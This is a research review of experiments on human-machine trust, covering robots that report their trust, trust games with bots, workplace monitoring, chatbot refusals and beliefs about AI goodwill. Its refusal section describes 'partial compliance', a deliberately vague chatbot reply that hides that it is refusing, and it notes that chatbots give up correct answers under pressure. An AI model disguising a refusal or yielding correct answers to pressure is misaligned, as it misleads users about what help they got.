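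Participants in the iCub experiment didn't know how accurate their partner was, so its deference was one of the few clues they had. An experimenter could instead show them the partner's record before the task. If people knew that a robot was right nine times in ten, they would learn much less about its competence from its deference, and any extra reliance on the susceptible version would be better evidence of reciprocity. The same test would suit chatbots, because they often give up correct answers under pressure. The experimenter could show people the records of two versions of a chatbot, one of which yields more than the other, and count how often people take each version's advice on the next question.

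### A robot that announces its trust

A partner that moves towards someone's answer only implies trust, whereas the robot in the Delft group's search-and-rescue game can state its trust in the player outright. Centeio Jorge and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to six versions of the game, about 20 to each. All the players were told beforehand that the robot would form beliefs about their competence and willingness. In five versions the robot reported these beliefs during the game, in different ways, and in the sixth it said nothing more about them. Afterwards the players rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales.

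| What the robot reported about its trust in the player | Trust in the robot | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| Short text explanations as its trust changed | 4.12 | 4.41 |
| Live charts with explanations | 4.24 | 4.31 |
| Text summaries with explanations, during and after the game | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| Chart summaries with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| A live bar chart with no explanations | no significant gain | no significant gain |

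All four versions with explanations scored significantly higher on trust than the baseline, by 0.43 to 0.58 points. On the face of it, this supports reciprocity, since people trusted a robot more when it told them about its trust in them.

The bar chart results count against that interpretation. The chart showed a green bar and an emoticon for each kind of task on which the robot trusted the player, making it the plainest display of trust in the experiment. Players apparently paid attention to it, since the robot's final estimate of their competence averaged 0.80, compared with 0.66 in the baseline group. They may have treated the chart as a guide to what the robot wanted from them. Yet they did not report significantly more trust in the robot, as they should have if being trusted were enough to make people trust in return. The explanations seem to have mattered more, and explanations can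 raise trust whatever they are about. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because the bar-chart group didn't differ significantly from the groups with explanations either.

The experiment also never compared a robot that trusted its players with one that did not, so the result can show the effect of a robot talking about trust but not the effect of its trusting players more. The robot's trust was high in every version, probably because the game encouraged people to cooperate, so most of what players heard about themselves was positive.

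The reciprocity argument is about reliance. Centeio Jorge and colleagues logged compliance, the share of the robot's suggested tasks that a player took on, and found no significant difference between versions. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference. Players' ratings of the robot did rise by about half a point, without any detectable change in compliance.

The study has other limits. It was a final project for computer science undergraduates, who recruited participants through their own networks. Of the 120 players, 89 had a background related to computer science and 96 were between 18 and 24. A different student built each way of communicating trust, so the versions differ in many details besides the ones in the table. All four positive comparisons also use the same baseline group, so a few unusually harsh raters in that group would inflate all four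 differences. Students wrote separate reports on their own versions before Centeio Jorge combined them, but these reports describe parts of one experiment and are not independent replications.

*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024), a master's thesis also from Delft, comes closer to a replication. It used a similar game but a different trust model and 40 new participants. The robot's trust in the player started at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose when the player answered its requests promptly, fell when the player ignored them, and otherwise drifted towards 0.5. The robot did what it could alone if its trust fell low enough, and asked for help even with jobs it could do alone if its trust was high. It followed these rules with everyone but explained its trust to only half of the players. The others received nearly the same messages without the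 explanations of trust.

Players who received the explanations rated their trust in the robot at 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the others rated theirs at 5.40. This difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in satisfaction or team score. Guan planned the study to detect only a large effect, of about 0.95 standard deviations. Some of the effects in the larger Delft experiment were about that size, so the thesis is modest evidence against those effects.

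Guan also asked players in an open question whether they had felt trusted. Nine players who received explanations wrote that the robot did not trust them, or did not trust them enough, compared with two who received none. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference, because in the middle of the game the robot did trust the group that received explanations less (0.50 against 0.59). But in both groups the robot decided whether to ask for help based on its opinion of the player, and few players without explanations seem to have noticed. This is the clearest evidence against the premise that people notice how much a system trusts them, since they may miss it unless the system tells them.

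The results of the two Delft experiments are consistent with people reciprocating a robot's trust. In the larger experiment, the robot mostly gave players favourable reports of its trust in them, and they trusted it more. In Guan's, the robot's trust in players fell towards the middle of the scale and it told them so, and their trust in it hardly changed. But the two studies used different robots and questionnaires, and chance could easily have produced the same pattern.

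### Games in which a machine trusts a person

Economists have a more exact way of making one party trust another, called the trust game. Kumar and colleagues had language models play it. According to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), most studies of people's trust in AI have not used this game.

*In bot we trust?* (2023) reports an experiment with a simpler version of the game. All 539 participants were second players, and were told that the first player, either a person or a bot, had passed up a guaranteed 30 credits for each player and left the decision to them. They could share, which gave each player 70 credits, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Of those trusted by a person, 58% shared, compared with 42% of those trusted by a bot.

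This game avoids several problems with the advice experiments. Participants could not miss the trust, because it was described in the instructions. Trusting could also cost the first player money, since a partner who took everything left them with less than the safe payment. And the trust did not indicate how competent the first player was, because the game has no right answer to be unsure about. If people return less to a bot here, the reason cannot be that its trust made it seem less competent. Either they see less goodwill in the bot's move or they feel less bound to repay it.

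The 42 per cent who shared are a substantial minority, and each gave up 30 credits. Some people may well feel an obligation to a machine that has trusted them. But all the participants had been trusted, so the experiment cannot show how many would have shared anyway. General fairness may also play a part, because people who scored higher on a personality scale for honesty and humility shared more, about equally with bots and with people. General attitudes to AI made no significant difference.

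People may share less with a bot simply because it has no use for money, and participants were not told whether the bot would be paid. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less likely. In its large online experiment, ChatGPT made decisions in place of a human partner, so the outcome still affected a person. People still showed less trust, and they were also less trustworthy, which in a trust game means returning less to a partner who has trusted them. Their behaviour did not get worse when they were uncertain whether a human or ChatGPT had made the decision.

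This suggests that people reciprocate a person's choice to trust them more readily than the benefit it brought. If so, under the premise about goodwill, people would be less likely to reciprocate a machine's trust, because they may not see it as anyone's choice. Another possible explanation is that people resented partners who left the decision to ChatGPT. Resentment can't explain every case, because a random draw assigned ChatGPT to some pairs, but the comparison pools these pairs with those in which the partner chose to delegate.

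People's reluctance to repay a machine may also depend on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with an earlier sample of 604 in the United States. They played either a one-shot trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with other people, while participants in Japan cooperated with both about equally. Zonca and colleagues ran the iCub experiment in Italy, and everyone in the larger Delft experiment lived in Europe, so either experiment might give different results in Japan.

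None of these games measures reliance, because the second player in a trust game takes no risk on the first. She only decides whether to reward the first player for having taken a risk on her. A person might feel obliged to share 140 credits with a bot and still see no reason to accept its estimate of a length. Treating these games as evidence about reliance means assuming that people repay trust by taking advice. The iCub experiment is the one that tested this assumption, and in its direct comparison people did not repay trust that way.

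How a language model behaves may affect whether people cooperate with it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas, games in which individual and shared interests conflict, and could exchange messages before playing. Some of the AI agents had a selfish persona, some a cooperative one and some a fair one. People cooperated about as often with the fair agents as with other people, but not as often with the selfish or cooperative ones. The fair agents broke some of their promises, much as human players did.

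An agent that cooperates with everybody in effect trusts everybody, yet people cooperated with it less than they do with humans. One explanation is that users learn nothing about themselves from trust that a system would have shown to anyone. Participants in the iCub experiment had no reason to think the robot's trust depended on them, because it deferred on a schedule, whether their estimates were good or bad.

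## Systems that show distrust of their users

The robot in the larger Delft experiment almost never distrusted its players, so the results can't show how people react to a distrustful system. A system can seem distrustful without saying so. Warehouse software may time a worker's breaks, a banking app may require a second confirmation before sending money, a chatbot may refuse a question about poisons, and a car may cut engine power at the speed limit. In each case, the person may conclude that the system, or whoever set it up, expects them to cheat, make mistakes or do harm.

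A user who reacts badly to a check may just be annoyed by the inconvenience. A confirmation takes time and a speed limiter can make a driver late, whatever they imply about the user. Customers may change banks because they feel insulted or because they are annoyed, so the change alone doesn't show that they felt distrusted. A better test would use a check that affects only people who would otherwise have fallen short of the standard it enforces. If people who would have met the standard anyway still react badly, inconvenience can't be the reason. Economists have run a similar test of how people react to checks imposed by other people.

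### The hidden costs of control

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a game between two players who were, in effect, a worker and an employer. The worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to the employer, who received double the amount given. Before the worker chose, the employer could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. Workers stated how much they would give with and without the minimum.

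In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, workers gave about 25 points on average when the employer left them free to choose and about 12 when the employer imposed a minimum of 5, even though that minimum takes nothing from a worker who would freely give 25. The averages were about 23 without a minimum and 17.5 with a minimum of 10, and they were nearly equal when the minimum was 20. Most of the workers who reacted negatively said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Falk and Kosfeld therefore measured felt distrust, but not separately from resentment at losing a choice that many of these workers would never have used.

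A minimum also benefits the employer by forcing selfish workers to give something. Suppose a minimum of 10 raises one worker's contribution from 0 to 10 and lowers another's from 30 to 15. The employer gains 10 points from the first worker and loses 15 from the second, so the employer would have done better to set no minimum. If more of the workers were selfish, the same minimum would help the employer.

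Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefits of setting a minimum. Their participants' answers to Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about motivation in imagined situations, however, were much like the original ones.

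To explain the mismatch, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever anyone chose. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits. People seem to react more strongly to control when no money is at stake. Studies in which people only imagine a monitoring system or a refusal may exaggerate the reaction for the same reason.

The hidden costs of control also depend on the setting. Research summarised in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) suggests that these costs vanish when people see the monitoring as legitimate, and that even weak monitoring reduces effort between people with social ties. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that the costs shrink when control comes through impersonal rules. Much software applies one rule to everybody,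 so its checks should be less insulting than a manager's.

### When an algorithm imposes the check

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's experiment directly compared decisions made by employers with decisions made by an algorithm. Each of the 244 workers was paired with an employer, another participant who earned money from their work. In each of five rounds, the workers had 90 seconds to move sliders to an exact midpoint, and they earned a fixed sum per slider. In some rounds they would earn nothing unless they placed at least 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on their group. The employer decided whether to impose this minimum in about half of the pairs, and an algorithm decided in the rest.

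Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found that workers placed about 2.4 more sliders, on an average of about 28, when a human employer imposed the minimum than when the employer did not. They found no detectable effect when the algorithm imposed it. Their coefficients imply a 95% range of roughly 0.8 fewer sliders to 1.3 more, so if the algorithm's minimum reduced output, the reduction was probably small.

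The gain under human control is less certain. Employers chose when to impose the minimum, while the algorithm imposed it at random, and the planned analysis of the first round alone found no effect of control by either. Workers whom the algorithm left alone also did better than workers whom a human left alone, the opposite of what we would expect if workers were responding to trust with gratitude. But the algorithm group had been nearly as far ahead in the practice round, before any controls began.

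Afterwards, workers could send some of their points to the employer in a trust game. Workers who had been controlled by a human were less likely to send any. They had complied and had apparently worked harder, but they trusted the employer less. Exploratory questions also suggested that people saw control by a human more negatively than control by an algorithm.

The algorithm in this experiment was unusually easy to forgive because the employer had no say in what it did, whereas employers choose most workplace software.

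### Electronic monitoring at work

*How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, describes a study in which 886 people responded to workplace scenarios. They perceived more invasion of privacy, felt more anxious about evaluation and accepted monitoring less when managers had access to the data. This fits the idea that employees attribute distrust to their employer rather than to the software. But managers who can see the data can also use it against employees, which is a good reason to worry even for employees who don't feel distrusted.

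*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 70 independent samples from earlier studies.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 |
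| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. On average, monitoring neither improved nor worsened people's performance. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, also concludes that the overall effect of monitoring on performance appears neutral.

None of the four outcomes measures whether employees feel distrusted. Counterproductive behaviour, which includes private internet use at work and wasting the employer's resources, comes closest to working around the system. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may mistreat the organisation in retaliation. The correlation could also arise because employers install more monitoring where staff already waste time, and only one of the studies of this behaviour took place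 in a laboratory. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from Ethical Systems, reports that staff turnover may rise with monitoring, perhaps because job satisfaction falls.

Monitoring was more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction and higher stress when the system gave employees feedback. Its correlation with job satisfaction was -0.31 with feedback and -0.10 without, and its correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and -0.02 without. Feedback reminds employees that someone is judging them, but it also adds pressure to work faster. To separate these effects, a study would have to ask employees what they think the monitoring implies about them, and the meta-analysis contains no such measure.

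### Cars that watch or restrain the driver

A driver can often turn off the features that check on her, so her settings give some indirect evidence of how she feels about them. In the cars that IIHS inspected, drivers left the speeding warning light on far more often than the chime. Both signal that the driver is speeding, so drivers seem to object more to the noise than to the criticism. Some of the owners who turned off even the silent warnings may have felt insulted, but they could equally have found that the car misread the speed limit. The settings also don't show whether the drivers who kept the warnings slowed down.

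Systems that check the driver's eyes or hands come closer to workplace monitoring. Some drivers have got around the hand check by hanging weights on the steering wheel so that its sensor registers a hand. They may resent the check or simply want their hands free. A speed limiter goes further than a warning or a camera because it overrules the driver. It should cause more offence if people mind losing a choice as much as Falk and Kosfeld's workers said they did.

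Direct evidence on whether drivers feel distrusted is scarce. A trial could test this by giving two groups of drivers the same camera and alerts, but telling one group that every car has them and the other that the car turned them on because of how they drove. Any difference in how often the two groups obeyed the alerts, covered the camera or switched the feature off would come from what the explanation implied about them.

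### Chatbots that refuse

The wording of a chatbot's refusal can accuse the user or avoid accusing her. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by the reason given: no reason, inability, the developer's policy, or an ethical objection that the request itself is harmful or wrong. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most tended to give the ethical objection.

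Li and colleagues regard an ethical objection as shifting blame onto the user, whereas a model that cites policy presents the limit as imposed from outside. A policy refusal therefore resembles an impersonal rule, which the work on hidden costs suggests would offend innocent users less. This remains a prediction, because they coded the models' wording and did not ask users how they felt. Their prompts were also all harmful, so the results don't show how often models lecture people who meant no harm.

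Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 exchanges with chatbots. Before each exchange the participant read a question together with a motive to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or might want jokes to turn against certain groups. The chatbot then either answered fully or used one of four kinds of refusal:

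- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of related information instead
- a vague answer with general information and no usable detail, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance

Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participant's motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which counts against the idea that refusals annoy people by implying bad intent. A humorist wrongly suspected of bad intent has more reason to feel insulted than a user who actually has it. However, participants were playing a part, and someone only pretending to collect jokes may not take a refusal personally.

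The questionnaire covered frustration (feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed) and disturbance (feeling bothered, hurt or distressed). Feeling hurt is the closest of these to feeling distrusted, but there was no item on whether the chatbot seemed to suspect participants. Participants also rated how likely they were to use the system again. The experiment did not track what they did next, such as rewording the question or trying another chatbot.

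Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't state a refusal. It may work partly because users who don't notice the refusal can't take offence at it. But those users also don't learn that they should look elsewhere, which could matter a lot to someone asking about a drug overdose.

*Beyond the Single Turn* provides better evidence that users can feel distrusted, since some of its users reported feeling insulted and surveilled. Their accounts can't show how common the feeling is, or whether different wording would have prevented it. To find out, an experimenter could let people ask their own innocent questions and refuse to answer, either by citing a rule for all users or by questioning their intentions. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues made that comparison.

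### Checks that people welcome

Many checks protect the person who undergoes them. A bank's confirmation screen can save a customer from her own typing errors as well as from thieves. Siegel and colleagues give the example of a location device, which an employer can use to track staff throughout the day or only to find them after an accident. People may also prefer an automated check to what it replaces. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a survey of gig workers who trusted their platform less because it seemed not to care about them, but trusted it more because it gave them flexibility and kept human managers from interfering.

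It is less clear that giving a reason removes the offence. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that employees had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. With chatbots, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that users generally prefer a refusal with an explanation and alternatives over a bare denial. But alternatives are useful in themselves, so the explanation may have little to do with this preference.

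Siegel and colleagues wanted to test whether monitoring does less harm when it serves employees' development, but they found too few studies to compare its effects on satisfaction or stress. There is also evidence that employers can't rely on giving reasons for monitoring. Ethical Systems describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which the most common justifications did not lead people to judge a company that monitored its staff heavily as more ethical.

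The reason a system gives may matter more than whether it gives one. A customer whose bank says it confirms every payment above £1,000 learns nothing about the bank's opinion of her. Telling her that her payment looks like money laundering is more specific, but it will probably offend her more than giving no reason would.

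## Beliefs about whether an AI system means well

A bank customer may feel insulted by a security check and still believe that it exists to protect her. Her belief about the bank's goodwill is separate from her belief about whether the bank trusts her. Researchers who study such beliefs often write about a system's "intentions", a word with two easily confused senses.

A user can be sure of an AI system's goal but unsure whether it means well, or the reverse. Suppose a satnav directs a driver off the motorway and into a retail park. She may infer that it is taking her to a petrol station, which helps her predict the next turn. She may still wonder whether the detour benefits her or a fuel company that pays for customers. A chess program's goal is obvious, though nobody supposes that it wants its opponent to do well. A user may also feel certain that an assistant is on her side while having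 no idea what it will do next.

### Guessing what a system is trying to do

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) uses "intention" to mean the specific goal an agent is trying to reach. In its example, a person and an AI agent must put out a fire. One has to fetch an extinguisher and the other has to reach a hydrant, and they can see each other but can't talk. The person is nearer the hydrant. If the AI predicts that she will simply go for the closest tool, it will take the long route to the extinguisher. If it predicts that she will watch it and adapt, it can head for the hydrant, and she will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

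In their model, the person starts with some belief about how likely each goal is and revises it after every move:

belief in a goal ∝ prior belief in it × probability of the observed moves if that were the goal

Suppose a person thinks the AI is equally likely to be heading for the hydrant or the extinguisher, and it then moves left. If an agent heading for the hydrant would make that move 80% of the time and one heading for the extinguisher 40% of the time, the probability she gives the hydrant rises from a half to two thirds. Yu and colleagues estimated how likely each move is from the moves of 190 people, rather than assuming that she expects the AI to move perfectly, because a model in which everyone takes the shortest path predicted only 45% of those people's moves. A model trained on the data predicted 79%.

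Close to 1,000 people took part in the experiments. In the main game, a person and an AI moved around a 64-square grid and earned points if they reached matching symbols without colliding. In one experiment, 300 people watched four to eight moves and guessed which of two goals each player had. When the AI had not learned to make its goal easy to read, they guessed correctly 55% to 60% of the time, little better than chance. They did much better with an AI that chose its moves partly to reveal its goal. In the last experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI designs. The design that took account of what its partner would believe about its goal achieved the best joint results.

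Players in these games had no reason to doubt the AI's goodwill, since they and the AI won or lost together. The improvement came from coordination alone. The players' poor guesses suggest that people would find it hard to judge goodwill from a system's behaviour, at least from a few moves. People who can barely tell which of two symbols a program is heading for may depend heavily on what others tell them about its motives.

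### Telling people that a chatbot cares

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested how much a description of a chatbot's motives affects people's judgments of it. All participants talked to the same mental health support chatbot. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that it had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. People who came to believe that the chatbot cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective.

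Participants accepted some descriptions of the chatbot more readily than others. Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that most people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it. In an interview for ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn says that the caring and neutral descriptions strongly directed people's beliefs, but he doesn't say the same of the manipulative one. A warning about a chatbot's motives may therefore be harder to get across than praise for them, which would matter to a regulator who hoped to protect people with warning labels.

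The descriptions also had a stronger effect when the model was more sophisticated and human-like. Current chatbots are far more capable than those of 2023, so descriptions of their motives might now have a stronger effect. But many users also have years of experience to weigh against what a company tells them.

The descriptions changed how participants talked to the chatbot, so their conversations differed as well as their ratings, even though the chatbot was the same. Pataranutaporn describes a feedback loop in which the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. Someone who expects care may write more openly and receive a warmer answer. Her high rating may then accurately reflect a better conversation that her belief helped create.

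Comparing people by what they believed instead of by what they had heard is also a problem, because the researchers assigned only the descriptions. A person who already likes AI is more likely to accept that a chatbot cares and more likely to rate it highly, even if neither opinion causes the other. Caring is also part of the job in mental health support, so a user who thinks that a chatbot cares about her already thinks it does something important well. The same description might raise a tax program's ratings much less. High ratings also do not show that people would act on the chatbot's advice.

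### Generous robots and robots that make promises

People can also form beliefs about a machine's goodwill from what it does. In *The Effects of Robots' Altruistic Behaviours and Reciprocity on Human-robot Trust* (2022), Chen, Zhai and Liu had 42 people play money games with virtual robots that behaved altruistically, selfishly or neutrally. The robots' altruism affected what people thought and felt about them and how far people trusted them in the games.

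The robots' altruism also made them seem more intelligent. In Chen and colleagues' statistical analysis, this impression accounted for at least part of altruism's effect on what people thought and felt about the robots, but not for its effect on behaviour. That last effect has a simpler explanation. A robot that has shared its money before will probably share again, so a player who wants to earn more should trust it whatever she thinks of its motives.

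A promise is similarly ambiguous. In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) had 162 people each play a game with a realistic humanoid robot, a plain box with a speaker, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both machines. If the participant opted out, both players received €5. If the participant opted in, the partner could either take €14 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die, which gave the partner €10 and the participant a five-in-six chance of €12. Before the participant decided, the partner either promised to roll or said something empty such as "Good luck!"

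| Partner | Went in after an empty message | Went in after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76% | 84% |
| Box with a speaker | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

With all three partners, a larger share of participants went in after a promise, but none of the increases was significant. Cominelli and colleagues then looked separately at participants who had rated their partner as fairly human-like. In that group, a promise from the actress raised the share who went in from 53% to 86%. For the robot, the share rose from 85% (11 of 13) to 100% (10 of 10), so the difference comes from only two participants who stayed out. Participants also gave the human-likeness ratings after the game, so having just trusted the robot may have made them more inclined to call it human-like.

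More people went in with either machine than with the actress. One possible reason is that a robot has no use for €14, so it has no obvious motive to cheat. The actress may also have been off-putting, since she had to keep her face still and wear the robot's hair and clothes.

Even a clear effect of promises would have been weak evidence about goodwill, because people can rely on a promise from someone who doesn't care about them. Mayer and colleagues treat keeping one's word as part of integrity.

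### Exploiting machines that cooperate

Karpus and colleagues report in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that Americans do not treat a machine well even when they expect it to treat them well. This finding counts against the idea that perceived goodwill leads people to cooperate. Their trust game has the same stakes as the one in *In bot we trust?*, and a second player who took the 100 points gained about 60 cents more than one who shared. The researchers told participants in the AI groups that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are.

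| What participants did | US, with AI | US, with a person | Japan, with AI | Japan, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First players who took the risk of trusting | 78% | 74% | 79% | 68% |
| Second players who shared | 34% | 75% | 56% | 66% |
| Second players who shared, among those who had expected cooperation | 35% | 80% | 60% | 71% |

Americans in the first player's role trusted the AI about as readily as they trusted a person. In the second player's role, 83% predicted that the AI would cooperate, but only about a third of those who predicted this and then had the chance to share did so. The AI had already cooperated by the time they chose, so fear of being cheated does not explain why the rest acted selfishly.

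In Japan, the gap between people and machines was smaller and not statistically significant, but it may not have been zero. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed there, if it was real. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated with an AI in 36% of cases and with a person in 49%, while the two Japanese figures were 41% and 42%, but the difference between the countries was not significant.

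Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in summer 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the American data are even older. People in either country may behave differently now that many of them talk to an AI every day.

Guilt is a possible explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 0.7, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a person. Japanese players who had exploited an AI reported 2.5. Karpus and colleagues speculate that anticipating guilt may hold people back, and they cite research in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions. The scores come only from players who took the money, so they can't show what restrained the others.

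If guilt is the explanation, people hold back from exploiting a machine when they believe it can be wronged, and believing that it means well is not enough. Expecting a machine to be kind can even make exploiting it more attractive, since a driver who knows that a driverless car will always give way can safely cut in front of it. The experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents is consistent with this, because people cooperated less with agents that had a cooperative persona than with other people.

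These findings do not show that people cooperate less whenever an AI is present. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed 236 participants in groups of three people and one computer-controlled player, which they labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The account grew by half and the four players split it equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 of a token to the contributor but 1.5 tokens to the group.

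Average contributions in the two kinds of group differed by 0.4 tokens, with a 90% range from 3.75 fewer in the AI groups to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues had instead predicted that people would contribute less alongside an AI. The programmed player's behavior also made no significant difference, although it gave everything in some groups and nothing in others. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and the others had given in the previous round.

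That last result helps reconcile this experiment with the American one. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how generous the AI had been. They also couldn't exploit only the AI, because anyone who held back tokens also took them from two other people. In the American trust game, a player who took the 100 points harmed only a machine. Mutzner and colleagues accept that their result may depend on hidden individual contributions and a human majority, and they cite an experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

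### Goodwill against competence

When people decide whether to take a machine's advice, competence is the obvious rival to goodwill, and the evidence so far favours competence.

Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026), in *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, asked 397 people in the United Kingdom to describe the partner they would like for a money game, which depended on the partner's honesty, and for a set of puzzles, which depended on the partner's intelligence. Participants weighted trustworthiness, competence, sociability and attractiveness. After an AI advised them on the weights, they rated the AI and could change their answers.

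Between 56% and 73% of people ignored the advice, depending on the task and the form the advice took. Those who rated the AI as more intelligent were more likely to follow it in both tasks. Those who rated it as more socially capable were less likely to follow it when choosing a partner for the money game, and no more likely to follow it for the puzzles. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues suggest that an AI with social skills may seem too much like another person, whose opinion people are free to ignore.

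The negative result needs careful reading. The analysis included both ratings at once, so it compares people who found the AI equally intelligent but differed in how socially capable they thought it was. The researchers also did not assign these opinions at random. Social capability is a poor measure of goodwill too, because someone who means harm can be socially capable.

In the same study, participants who said they trusted the AI seem mostly to have meant that it was intelligent. Participants answered three questions about trust, such as whether the AI gave good advice, and their answers correlated with their ratings of its intelligence at 0.92 and 0.94 in the two tasks. The correlations were so high that the researchers had to drop trust from their analysis.

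Perceived goodwill may also raise reliance by making a system seem more capable. Pataranutaporn's participants thought a caring chatbot performed better, and Chen's thought altruistic robots were more intelligent. If this is the main way perceived goodwill raises reliance, it should matter less to users who already know how accurate the system is.

But participants in the partner-selection study had little reason to think about goodwill, because the AI had nothing to gain from misleading them. By contrast, a claimant who thinks an insurance company's claims chatbot works for the insurer has more to fear from a clever chatbot than from a stupid one, so believing that it is competent could make her rely on it less. Experiments without a conflict of interest can't detect this effect, and they probably underestimate how much goodwill matters when interests conflict.

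Shared values lie somewhere between goodwill and competence. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and gave each of them three AI advisers. Take someone who values caring for others above achievement and must choose between her friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Her advisers would answer as follows:

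- One shares her reasons and her likely decision, and tells her to go because being there shows Maya that she cares.
- One shares only her likely decision, and tells her to go because it will strengthen her reputation.
- One shares only her reasons, and tells her to stay at home because a lasting friendship doesn't require her to overstretch herself.

After reading the answers to each of eight dilemmas, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared their decision for reasons they cared less about 29% of the time. They may have preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons partly because they wanted to hear the other side from somebody who understood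 them. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so the adviser that "disagreed" may sometimes have recommended what the person would have done.

The preference faded when participants considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. For these tasks they could also choose no adviser, and they did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Among the people who would let an adviser act, none of the three advisers was clearly more popular than the others. Participants had not seen how the advisers would handle these new tasks, so an adviser's good reasons in the past were only indirect evidence of what it would do.

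An adviser's values are closer to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity than to goodwill. An AI could reason from a user's own principles without caring about her, and Park and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they thought the AI cared about them. Their results suggest that people are more willing to listen to an AI that shares their values. People seem to want something more before they let it act, perhaps proof of competence or a way to step in.

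### Descriptions of autonomy and sentience

A system that acts for its user needs some independence, but independence can look threatening. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In some descriptions Corion was autonomous, meaning that it governed itself. In one of these, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped the calculations it was doing and decided to read about wind instead. In other descriptions Corion was sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel, and it took intense pleasure in the breeze. In the rest, it had both qualities or neither.

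Participants then rated how much they agreed that AI may be harmful, for instance to future generations. Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The effect was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and weaker in the largest one. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm in one experiment and had no significant effect in the other two.

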